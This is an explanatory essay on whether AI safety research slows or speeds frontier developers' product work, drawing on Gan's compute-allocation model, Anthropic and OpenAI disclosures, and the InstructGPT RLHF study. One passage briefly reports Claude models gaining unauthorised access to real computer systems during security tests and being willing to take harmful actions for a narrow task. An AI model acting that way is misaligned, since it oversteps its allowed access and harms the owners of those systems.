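# Does AI safety research slow or speed a developer's product work?

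## What "substitute" and "complement" mean here

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build general-purpose AI models, which can write text and computer code, analyse images and do many other tasks. People in the field call these companies frontier developers because their models are the most capable at any given time. A developer first trains a model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts large bodies of text and other data well. Further training then fits the model to particular tasks. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that improvement comes increasingly from this later stage and from letting a finished model use more computing power on each answer. The developer sells access to the model to individuals through apps and to businesses that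 build it into their own software.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) divides a developer's computing power ("compute") into three uses: serving customers, training stronger models and testing better methods, and making those models less likely to cause harm.

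Capability research is work meant to make models able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Product work is everything that turns a model into something a customer will pay for, including capability research aimed at customers, engineering, release and the daily work of serving answers. The two only partly overlap. An experiment with a design that no product will use for years is capability research but hardly product work, and building a billing system is product work that involves no research. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm.

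### The kinds of safety research

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts the field into eleven kinds of work, two of which had no papers from the three companies in that period.

| Kind of research | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
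| Enhancing human feedback | Find better ways to use people's judgements in training, above all where people struggle to judge a model's output |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's weights into concepts that a person can follow |
| Robustness | Improve a model's worst behaviour on strange or unfamiliar inputs |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities, to inform decisions about training and release |
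| Power-seeking tendencies | Study whether models tend to seek power, and how to prevent it |
| Honest AI | Get models to give an accurate account of their beliefs and reasoning |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs about their behaviour |
| Unlearning | Deliberately make a model worse at certain dangerous tasks |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple cases of deception or other worrying behaviour and try out remedies on them |
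| Multi-agent safety | Study the risks that arise when AI systems interact |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the danger from a model even if it is inclined to act against its developer's intentions |

Delaney and colleagues' list is somewhat narrow. It leaves out work on systems already in use and on making models harder to steal. A fuller list would add safeguards, meaning the filters, monitors and access limits that surround a model once customers have it.

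Some of these projects belong to more than one category. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters judge a model's outputs and further training makes the model more likely to produce outputs that raters would call helpful. Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot much more useful to its users. Delaney and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear boundary" between safety and capabilities research. A newer example comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post written after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to faults in the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A business that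 uses an AI agent to tidy its database would also want that fault fixed.

This overlap makes safety work hard to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, covers how the company divides its compute, among other things. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*, about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in a sample week in July, and the company counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Counting some of that shared compute as safety work would give a higher figure for the same week.

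Defining each kind of research by its aim leaves open whether safety research helps a product. If safety research meant "work that does not advance capability", then by definition it could never help a product. When research is defined by aim, RLHF counts as both safety and capability research, and we still need evidence to know its effects.

### The definition

In economics, two activities are complements if doing more of one increases the return to doing more of the other. This is stricter than the everyday sense of going well together. Milgrom and Roberts (1994) use this definition in *Complementarities and Systems* and credit it to Edgeworth. It does not require prices or continuous quantities, only a sense of "more" and "less", so it suits untidy choices such as how to organise a laboratory.

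Let P(safety, capability) be a firm's payoff, where each entry is 1 if the firm does the activity and 0 if it does not. Safety research and capability research are complements if

P(1,1) − P(0,1) > P(1,0) − P(0,0).

The left side is what safety research adds at a firm that also does capability research, and the right side is what it adds at a firm that does not. If the left side is smaller, the two kinds of research are substitutes. If the sides are equal, neither affects the other's return.

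An invented firm makes this concrete. The figures are its yearly profit in millions of dollars, before it pays any research team.

| | No capability research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|
| No safety research | 60 | 100 |
| Safety research | 70 | 130 |

Safety research adds 30 when the firm also does capability research (130 − 100) and 10 when it does not (70 − 60). Since 30 exceeds 10, the two kinds of research are complements. The relation is symmetric, as Milgrom and Roberts point out. Capability research adds 60 with safety research and 40 without it, so the gap is again 20. The firm gains 70 by doing both, which is more than the sum of the separate gains (10 + 40 = 50).

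Real firms choose how much of each kind of research to do, not just whether to do it. For amounts s of safety research and c of capability research, complements have a positive cross-derivative, ∂²P/∂s∂c > 0, and substitutes have a negative one. The function P = 60 + 10s + 40c + 20sc reproduces all four figures in the table. An extra unit of safety research adds 10 + 20c to P, which grows with c. The cross-derivative is 20, the coefficient on sc, which economists estimate when they test for complements in company data. If that coefficient were −5 instead, doing both would yield 105, and safety research would add 5 at a firm that does capability research and 10 at one that does not. The two would then be substitutes, but each would still add to P, and a firm would not have to give up one to have the other.

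### One team, two activities

Suppose the firm in the table has one research team already on its payroll and cannot find another. It can reach 60, 70 or 100 but not 130, so it puts the team on capability research and does no safety research. The two kinds of research are still complements, but they compete for the same team, so an outsider who saw the team assigned to capability research every year might well conclude that they are substitutes.

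Milgrom and Roberts model these two matters separately. The payoff function determines whether one activity raises the return to another, and the set of feasible choices determines whether a firm can increase one without cutting the other. Their best-known result is that when activities are complements, a change that favours one leads the firm to do more of all of them. This holds only if the firm can do more of one activity without doing less of another, which a fixed stock of people or chips prevents.

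An older meaning of the words, from price theory, adds to the confusion. In that sense, two inputs are complements if a higher price for one lowers the use of the other. *Revisiting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes* (2024) presents both meanings and uses "gross complements" and "gross substitutes" only for the effect of prices on demand. Two inputs can be complements in one sense but not the other, and the table shows how.

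Suppose a foundation offers the one-team firm a grant of 35 for doing safety research. Safety alone now brings 105, more than the 100 from capability alone, so the team switches from capability research to safety research. The two behave as substitutes in the price sense, because making safety research cheaper has reduced capability research, though nothing in the table has changed. Now suppose a different firm with the same table can hire as many teams as it will pay for, at 45 for a capability team and 35 for a safety team. Without a grant, it does best by hiring nobody, which leaves it with 60, compared with 55 from capability alone, 35 from safety alone and 50 from both. The same grant of 35 raises the payoff from doing both to 85, above every alternative, so the firm hires both teams. A funder who offered the grant to slow capability research would succeed at the first firm but cause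 the second to start doing it.

Because the definition applies to any payoff function P, two activities can be complements for one party and substitutes for another. In Gan's model, for example, the danger of losing control of AI rises with capability, and safety knowledge scales that danger down. Suppose a stronger model raises the monthly chance of catastrophe from 1 to 2 percent (figures chosen only for illustration). Knowledge that halves the danger then removes half a percentage point with the weaker model and a whole point with the stronger one. The public cares about danger avoided, so safety knowledge is worth more to it as capability rises. A developer's profit need not follow the same pattern, and profit is not always a developer's whole payoff. Anthropic, for instance, is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the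 people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Whether safety research and product work are substitutes or complements can also depend on the rules a firm faces. A test for dangerous abilities may earn a developer nothing in a market where nobody asks for the result. Once a law or the developer's own policy sets a release threshold (a safety standard that a model must meet before its developer trains it further, uses it internally or sells it), the developer needs the same test to bring a strong model to market, and the test becomes more valuable as the model gets stronger.

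### Four separate questions

"Does safety research slow product work?" can mean any of these:

- Do the two draw on the same chips, people or time?
- Does a result in one directly advance the other?
- Does doing one raise the extra return from doing the other?
- Does a safety finding change the date on which a product goes on sale?

The invented table covers only the question about returns. Competition for resources comes from a separate fact, that there is a single team. The extra 20 from doing both might come from a training method that improves the model, or from customers who trust a powerful model only if someone has tested it. The four figures don't show which, and they don't include any dates.

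Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in a filing quoted by Gan, so a chip being used for safety research is unavailable for product work. But a project can compete with product work for one resource while using little of another. Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of its safety effort because some safety research relies more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Such research leaves the chips to the product teams but occupies researchers those teams might have wanted. The example of the one-team firm shows that we can't infer returns from which resource is scarce.

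A direct advance from one kind of work to another is a spillover, and RLHF is the obvious case. It is tempting to treat a spillover as proof of complementarity. Suppose, though, that RLHF and a capability team's own methods would cure many of the same unhelpful answers. A firm might then earn 60 with neither, 90 with RLHF alone, 100 with the capability methods alone and 110 with both. RLHF adds 30 by itself and only 10 on top of the other methods. The safety technique has improved the product, and the two are still substitutes. (Spillovers can also be harmful: researchers call the performance lost, or the cost added, in making a model safer the alignment tax.)

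Safeguards show the reverse combination. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A filter that blocks such help adds nothing to what a model can do, so there is no spillover to capability. The filter is worth close to nothing on a weak model, but it may be what allows the company to sell a strong one, in which case safeguards and capability research are complements. It is hard to say how large this effect was in 2025, since nobody can observe whether the companies would have released the same models without the extra safeguards.

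Release dates can move for reasons that have little to do with the other three questions. A safety evaluation may use few chips and advance no other research, but its result can still stop a product. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model after it did poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, The Indian Express reported, citing the company's prospectus. Safety research can continue during such delays. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper on compute, models a pause that halts capability research while safety research continues.

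A delay can even reverse the answer about returns, turning complements into substitutes. If, in the first table, a safety finding delays the firm's product by three months and the firm permanently loses 10 a month in sales, the payoff from doing both falls from 130 to 100. Safety research then adds nothing at a firm with capability research and 10 at a firm without it. But if the finding averted a scandal that would have cost the firm more than 30, the firm still came out ahead, so the calculation has to include what would have happened after an earlier release.

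### Who has to pay

Firms will do safety research unprompted if it pays for itself, but otherwise someone must require or fund it, which is why the answer matters in practice. Paying for itself is different from being a complement, however. In the first table, safety research adds 30 at a firm that already does capability research. The firm will hire a safety team that costs 20 but not one that costs 40, even though the two activities are complements in both cases.

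Complementarity does determine whether safety research becomes more or less valuable as capability research grows. In the formula above, a unit of safety research is worth 10 + 20c. Doubling capability research from c = 1 to c = 2 raises that value from 30 to 50, so the safety team that cost too much at 40 is now worth hiring. If the two were substitutes, the value would fall and growth would push safety research out. The difference is considerable in an industry growing as fast as this one. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to figures in The Indian Express. Such growth brings some safety research with it if safety and capability research are complements in profit and developers can find the staff and chips for both. If they are substitutes, waiting for the market to produce safety research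 makes things worse.

Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the returns on its safety investments are unclear and that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. The company also wrote in the prospectus that "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. Neither statement is strong evidence, because a prospectus is meant to sell shares and its lawyers have good reason to list whatever might go wrong. Still, a company that has built its reputation on safety would presumably have given a firmer figure for the return if it had one.

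Even a firm that knew its own returns exactly would undercount the benefits of safety work, because P counts harm to outsiders only where it comes back to the firm through lawsuits, lost customers or regulation. Suppose the safety team that costs 40 and adds 30 to profit also spares people outside the firm harm worth 50. The firm declines to hire the team, and everyone together is 40 worse off. A grant of slightly more than 10, or a rule requiring the team, would lead the firm to hire it. Delaney and colleagues thought in 2024 that three kinds of research might progress slowly without such outside help: model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design.

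Slowing down is harder to fund with a grant, since one developer's losses depend on what its competitors do in the meantime. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow the pace of development only if the whole industry does the same.

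## Competition for chips, staff and time

A developer that wants to do more safety research has to find chips for it, and most of its chips already have a use. Gan writes the division of one developer's compute as an equation:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share of chips for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers (i stands for inference, which means running a finished model). The shares sum to one, so raising s means lowering x or i. The model therefore assumes competition for chips and cannot prove it exists. It is useful for showing how much each side loses when chips are reallocated. Gan starts with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, and calls this full speed.

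A second equation gives the pace at which the developer's models improve:

pace = φ(F)(xK)^ε

F is capability, on a scale from 0 (an AI that can automate coding) to 1 (an AI that outperforms top human experts). K is the developer's total compute, so xK is the part used for capability research. Research productivity, φ(F), is the progress that a given amount of research compute yields when the best model has capability F. Gan assumes it rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1, because stronger models help build their successors. The exponent ε, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the pace of research responds to compute. Gan sets it at ½, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

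### The delay from moving five points

Suppose the developer doubles safety research from 5 to 10 percent of compute by taking chips from capability research, which falls from 50 to 45 percent. Capability research keeps 90 percent of its chips, and its pace falls to √0.9, or about 95 percent, of what it was.

The delay depends on how fast the whole stock grows. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, so (xK)^½ doubles every twelve. The research effort that a developer has accumulated by month t is then proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. At full speed it finishes in month 18, with a total of 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83. The slower developer needs the same total, because φ depends on the capability it has reached and not on the date, but it accumulates effort at 0.949 of the rate:

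0.949 × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83

2^(t/12) ≈ 2.93

t ≈ 18.6 months

Doubling safety research in this way delays the finish by about 0.6 months, or 18 days in a year and a half. If the stock of chips were constant, the same cut would delay it by almost a month. Growth in the stock shortens the delay because the slower developer owns more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. For the same reason, halving capability research delays the finish by only 4.1 months in Gan's example.

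The result is sensitive to the assumed value of ε. With ε = 1, the same five-point shift delays the finish by 0.8 months, and with ε = 0.3, by 0.4 months. Gan also considers a case in which safety compute advances capability at a fifth of the rate of research compute, which reduces the delay to slightly under half a month. Even much larger transfers delay the finish by weeks rather than years in this scenario. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors for developers to put at least a third of their research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. If that meant a third of all research compute, and the whole increase came from capability research, the finish would be about 1.8 months late.

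The developer could instead take the five points from customers. Every new level of capability then arrives on its original date, but customers get less service until the work is finished. Gan values service by the square root of its quantity, so a cut from 45 to 40 percent loses 1 − √(40/45), or 5.7 percent, of its value. Over the 18 months, that is roughly equal to losing the service for one month.

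### When each source is cheaper

Gan compares the two sources by how much service customers lose for each unit of danger removed. The model contains no prices, and its decision-maker is a regulator rather than a company seeking profit, so "cheaper" means that customers lose less service for the same reduction in danger.

Slowing capability research also hurts customers. They get better models later, and they wait longer for the chips that capability research will release once it is finished. How much the wait for chips hurts them depends on how many of those chips they could use. Slower research gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability, but it also keeps the developer at each dangerous level for longer. In Gan's baseline the first effect is larger, and a point of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than a point taken from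 customers.

Gan makes the main comparison after customers have given up enough chips to raise safety research to 14.8 percent. If customers can use all the chips released at the end, they lose 68 percent more service when the next percentage point comes from capability research than when it comes directly from them. The extra 25 percent of safety does not justify the additional loss. If they can use none of the released chips, they lose 6 percent less service when the point comes from capability research, which is then clearly the better choice.

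| Condition in Gan's model | Cheaper source of the next safety chip |
|---|---|
| Customers can use more than 63.5% of all chips once research is finished | Customers |
| Customers can use less than 63.5% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with less than 42% of compute | Customers, even if they can use none of the released chips |
| Capability research starts with more than 64% | Capability research, even if customers can use all the released chips |
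| Customers must give up more than 30.2% of their service | Capability research, even if customers can use all the released chips |

The first four rows apply when customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the service they would have received at full speed. Gan tests limits from 2.3 to 69.1 percent, and the 63.5 percent dividing line rises throughout that range. It rises because each further chip taken from customers harms them more as their share shrinks, whereas the harm from slowing research does not grow in this way. A cautious programme might reasonably take chips only from customers, but an ambitious one would also have to slow capability research.

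How quickly the value to customers rises with the quantity of service matters at least as much. If value rises with the fourth root of quantity instead of the square root, capability research is the cheaper source in every case. If it rises with the three-quarter power, customers are the cheaper source even when they can use none of the released chips. Nobody has a good long-run estimate of this curve for AI services, so the table is more useful for showing what to measure than for advising a particular company.

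The timing of the transfer also affects how much customers lose. At the same limit of 11.5 percent, Gan's best plan starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability scale. Customers lose little when chips are moved early, because the stock of chips is small and the models are weak, and the safety knowledge gained early protects all later development. This plan lowers the probability of losing control of AI to 51 percent, compared with 58 percent when the safety share stays constant and 75 percent at full speed.

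Those probabilities come from a scenario. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the productivity of safety research to match another of the group's judgements. Starting from 25 percent instead changes the risk figures but not the 63.5 percent dividing line. The line does move if safety research is less productive. At a tenth of the assumed productivity, customers are the better source even if they can use none of the released chips, because slowing down then mostly prolongs the exposure to danger.

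### Compute in Anthropic's accounts

According to Gan, the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its share sale implies that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 percent and then at least 73 percent, went to research, model development, the company's own use and people who use Claude for free.

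Since 73 percent is above the 64 percent in the table, Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. This is plausible but uncertain, because counting free users, who are part of the product, and the company's internal use could bring the research share below 64 percent. These shares also change quickly. Estimates Gan collects put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

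The accounts do not report safety separately. Anthropic told investors that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The figure of about 6 percent of research compute came from a different publication and relied on best-effort labels for a single week. If research took 73 percent of all compute, 6 percent of that would be 4.4 percent of the total, close to the 5 percent that Gan assumes. We cannot tell from one week of data whether safety's share is rising or falling, so we cannot tell whether product work is crowding it out.

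The filing gives more detail on how fixed the supply of chips is. Anthropic must book much of its capacity years in advance, and its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $269 billion, according to figures in The Indian Express. In any given month, a safety team can get more chips only if another team gets fewer. Over a year, the supply can grow enough for both to get more. If a developer's chips grew fourfold in a year, as Anthropic's spending on computing roughly did, it could double safety's share from 5 to 10 percent and still give all other work 3.8 times as many chips as before.

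Developers also have room to buy more chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Buying more chips eases the competition between safety and product teams but does not end it, because product teams could also use the new chips.

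### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and later transfers

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge covered a fixed amount of compute, so OpenAI could have kept it in full while safety's share of the company's total compute fell. If a developer's compute doubled every year, 20 percent of its 2023 stock would be 2.5 percent of what it had three years later.

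OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of this compute its safety researchers received. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, which summarises a New Yorker profile of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reports that the company disbanded safety-focused teams and allegedly scaled back safety measures. Closing a team doesn't prove that its compute went to products, since other groups may have taken over the work. The pledge included no yearly amounts that an outsider could check, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI gave up.

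Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had shifted between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training towards safety work, including monitoring. The interview was published on 30 September 2026. Chen is in a position to know, because he or the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, decides where research compute goes, according to an interview with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026) summarises. In that interview, Brockman also called dividing compute the company's hardest problem.

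Chen identified training as the work that loses chips. In Gan's scenario, moving 5 to 10 percent of all compute out of capability research would delay an 18-month path by 0.6 to 1.3 months. If Chen meant 5 to 10 percent of the compute used for training, the delay would be about half as long. Neither range is a forecast for OpenAI, whose shares and growth may be quite different.

Safety work includes monitoring, which also competes for chips. A research project has a budget and an end date, but the cost of monitoring grows with the amount of computing monitored. A developer that doubled its training would also double its monitoring bill, unless it found a cheaper method. In August, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that increase applied to every training run,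 a fixed budget would pay for 17 percent less training, and Gan's path would lengthen by about a month.

### Anthropic's staff moves

Anthropic has disclosed more about staff. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April 2026. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a separate transfer. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable had already joined teams for compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were moving.

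These numbers are substantial, but much of the work is not research. The April group went into security, which includes controlling what can enter and leave the company's computers, and some of the November group went into compliance. The number of safety researchers may have changed much less.

The moves also drew on different parts of the business. Losing product engineers should first delay features, apps and tools for customers while the next model stays on schedule, whereas losing capability engineers should first delay the next model and not current products. A single total for "staff lost to safety" would hide this difference.

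Security work can also slow employees who aren't assigned to it. Nolan reports that Anthropic tightened access to its systems and, by default, blocked most internet traffic leaving its computing clusters. An engineer who now needs permission to download a software package loses time, and that loss doesn't appear in staff figures.

### From "staff moved" to "product slowed"

How much these transfers slow product work depends on how output changes with staff, so the transfers alone don't measure the slowdown. In an invented example, a product group of 1,000 loses 150 people. Its output falls by 15 percent if output is proportional to staff, or by 8 percent if output follows the square root of staff, as research pace follows compute in Gan's model. Both figures assume that everyone was fully occupied, equally suited to both jobs and impossible to replace.

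#### Idle capacity

Staff or chips with nothing urgent to do can move to safety research with little effect on product work. There is little sign of idle chips in normal times, though. Brockman told Kantrowitz in an April 2026 interview that OpenAI would not have enough compute for even its two top product priorities, a personal assistant and an AI for hard problems (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Anthropic told investors that its demand for compute had historically exceeded its capacity. On this evidence, giving chips to safety research does take them away from product work.

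Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks because it wanted stronger safeguards first. Amodei presented the November transfer as a use of the time gained. Engineers who would have run that training presumably had less to do, so moving them took less away from product work than it would have in a normal month. Anyone who saw only the transfer and the late model could easily conclude that the transfer had delayed the model, when in fact the delay had freed the staff.

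Chips may be harder than staff to reassign during a pause. Anthropic warned investors that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that is poorly suited to the new needs. A cluster built for training could then sit partly idle even while customers wait for service, and lending the idle chips to safety researchers would take almost nothing away from product work.

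#### Different skills

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates the engineering that goes into a new model, such as writing code and setting up infrastructure, from the research. An engineer who has built payment systems may be very good at securing servers but of little help in working out why a model deceives its users. If so, moving that engineer into security takes time away from product work but not from capability research, which the engineer would not have done anyway.

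When someone moves from product work to safety work that doesn't suit their skills, the product team loses an experienced person and the safety team gains a beginner who takes up other people's time. Staff counts show this as an even exchange. They could also understate the gain from a move, if a few good engineers build tools that many safety researchers had been waiting for.

#### Hiring

The right comparison is with the product team Anthropic would otherwise have had, not the one it had the month before. If it would have hired 150 security engineers anyway and moved its own people because they could start at once, product teams lost them only until recruits arrived. Anthropic probably had enough money to hire by the time of the second transfer, since its share sale on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. But experienced people are harder to find than money, and a recruit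 needs months to learn a large company's code. To measure the loss, an outsider would have to know how many posts Anthropic refilled, how quickly it did so, and whether it would have made those hires anyway.

#### AI labour

AI systems now do much of the work that the transferred engineers used to do. Anthropic reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code going into its products and systems. More code does not necessarily mean more finished work, however, and The Decoder describes the real gain in productivity as unclear. OpenAI, using a different measure, reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

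Better evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator that examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the speedup to AI, also with much uncertainty. The examination began months after the first product engineers started moving to security. Models evidently improved quickly after that transfer, but they might have improved faster without it, and METR's measure would not include a delay to apps or customer tools.

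AI agents do not always reduce what a product team loses when an engineer moves to safety research. The team loses little if the agents can carry on without the engineer. But if each engineer directs several agents and checks their output, the team loses some of the agents' work as well as the engineer's own. METR found that AI sped up work mainly by helping researchers, and that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. This suggests that losing senior capability researchers would still slow product work.

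Safety teams can use the same agents instead of taking people from products. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which nine copies of Claude proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. They closed 97 percent of the task's performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The agents used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour each, which is very little for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing every quarter. A single task with a clear score suits AI agents, and much safety research has no such score. Where this approach works, a safety team needs fewer of the product team's engineers but more of its chips.

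## Whether safety training improves or degrades the model

A safety project takes chips and people from product work regardless of its results. If it changes how a developer trains its models, it also changes the product, and customers may like the new version more or less. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports both improvements and declines in one experiment at OpenAI, which used RLHF to turn GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time, into InstructGPT.

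### How RLHF works

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks. When someone asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote more requests for stories, as if continuing a page of writing exercises.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help correct this. They first wrote demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts from customers and the contractors.

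The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second AI model whose only output is a score. Let r(x, y) be its score for answer y to prompt x. When a contractor preferred y₁ to y₂, training reduces

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

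Here σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) converts d, the difference in scores, into a predicted probability that a person prefers y₁. Equal scores give 50 percent and a loss of 0.69, while a lead of 2 for y₁ gives 88 percent and a loss of 0.13. Reducing the loss therefore pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected answers.

In the last step, optimisation, the model writes answers to some 31,000 prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. It maximises the average of

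r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before this step began. The second term penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, where it might find strange answers that the reward model overrates. People have to rank answers to only tens of thousands of prompts, because the reward model can score as many more answers as the developer wants.

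During training, the contractors put helpfulness first, even when a request was potentially harmful, and they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The experiment therefore tested whether OpenAI could make a model do what people intend. Many later studies use "safety training" to mean training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which this experiment did not do.

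### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at every size. At the largest size they chose it 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples that steered it towards following instructions. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. On tasks where the answer should use only a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

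These judges were paid contractors following OpenAI's guidelines, so their preferences are only indirect evidence of what customers prefer. But contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences to those who had. OpenAI acted on the result by making the InstructGPT models, built with techniques from its alignment research, the default in the service it sold to software developers, as it announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

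The same training made GPT-3 worse on several standard tests, a loss the researchers called an alignment tax. The scores below, from the longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, are for the largest model, with worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with original training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
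| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Judging what a text implies (RTE) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The last column shows the effect of OpenAI's remedy, which was to also train the model, during the optimisation step, on some of the text from which GPT-3 had originally learned. This kept the older skills in use, and the contractors liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without this text. Strengthening the penalty β did not work as well, and the smallest model did not recover its scores even with β at 100 times its usual value.

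Mixing in text from GPT-3's original training reduced the loss in test scores but doubled the training time of the optimisation step. The extra computing was manageable for OpenAI, since training the largest InstructGPT took only 1.6 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. Test scores did not fully recover, however. Without worked examples in the prompt, the score on DROP fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing in the old text raised it only to 15.2.

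Contractors could prefer a model that had lost these skills because customers rarely needed them. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of the prompts in OpenAI's data, while classification and question answering, which standard tests mostly measure, made up about 18 percent. A developer that looked only at the tests would have concluded that RLHF without the remedy damaged its product.

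RLHF and capability research are complements only if RLHF adds more to a stronger model. The preference results do not show this, but one set of scores on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions, does suggest it. On automatic scoring with the standard prompt, RLHF with the remedy raised the share of true and informative answers by 9 percentage points for the smallest model, 28 for the middle one and 44 for the largest. The pattern is less regular with other prompts, and more truthful answers may not increase profit.

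### Did RLHF speed up the whole industry?

A safety technique that makes products more attractive could also draw money into AI and speed the development of the systems that safety researchers worry about. Some of those researchers made this complaint about RLHF, and it gained force when OpenAI's ChatGPT became hugely popular in the winter of 2022–23. Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, responded to them in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023).

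Christiano argued that researchers have to build the simple version of a method before they can study how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate before a human judge, use the same components. Avoiding RLHF would also have hidden how capable the models already were, so progress might have been slower at first and more abrupt later. In a footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

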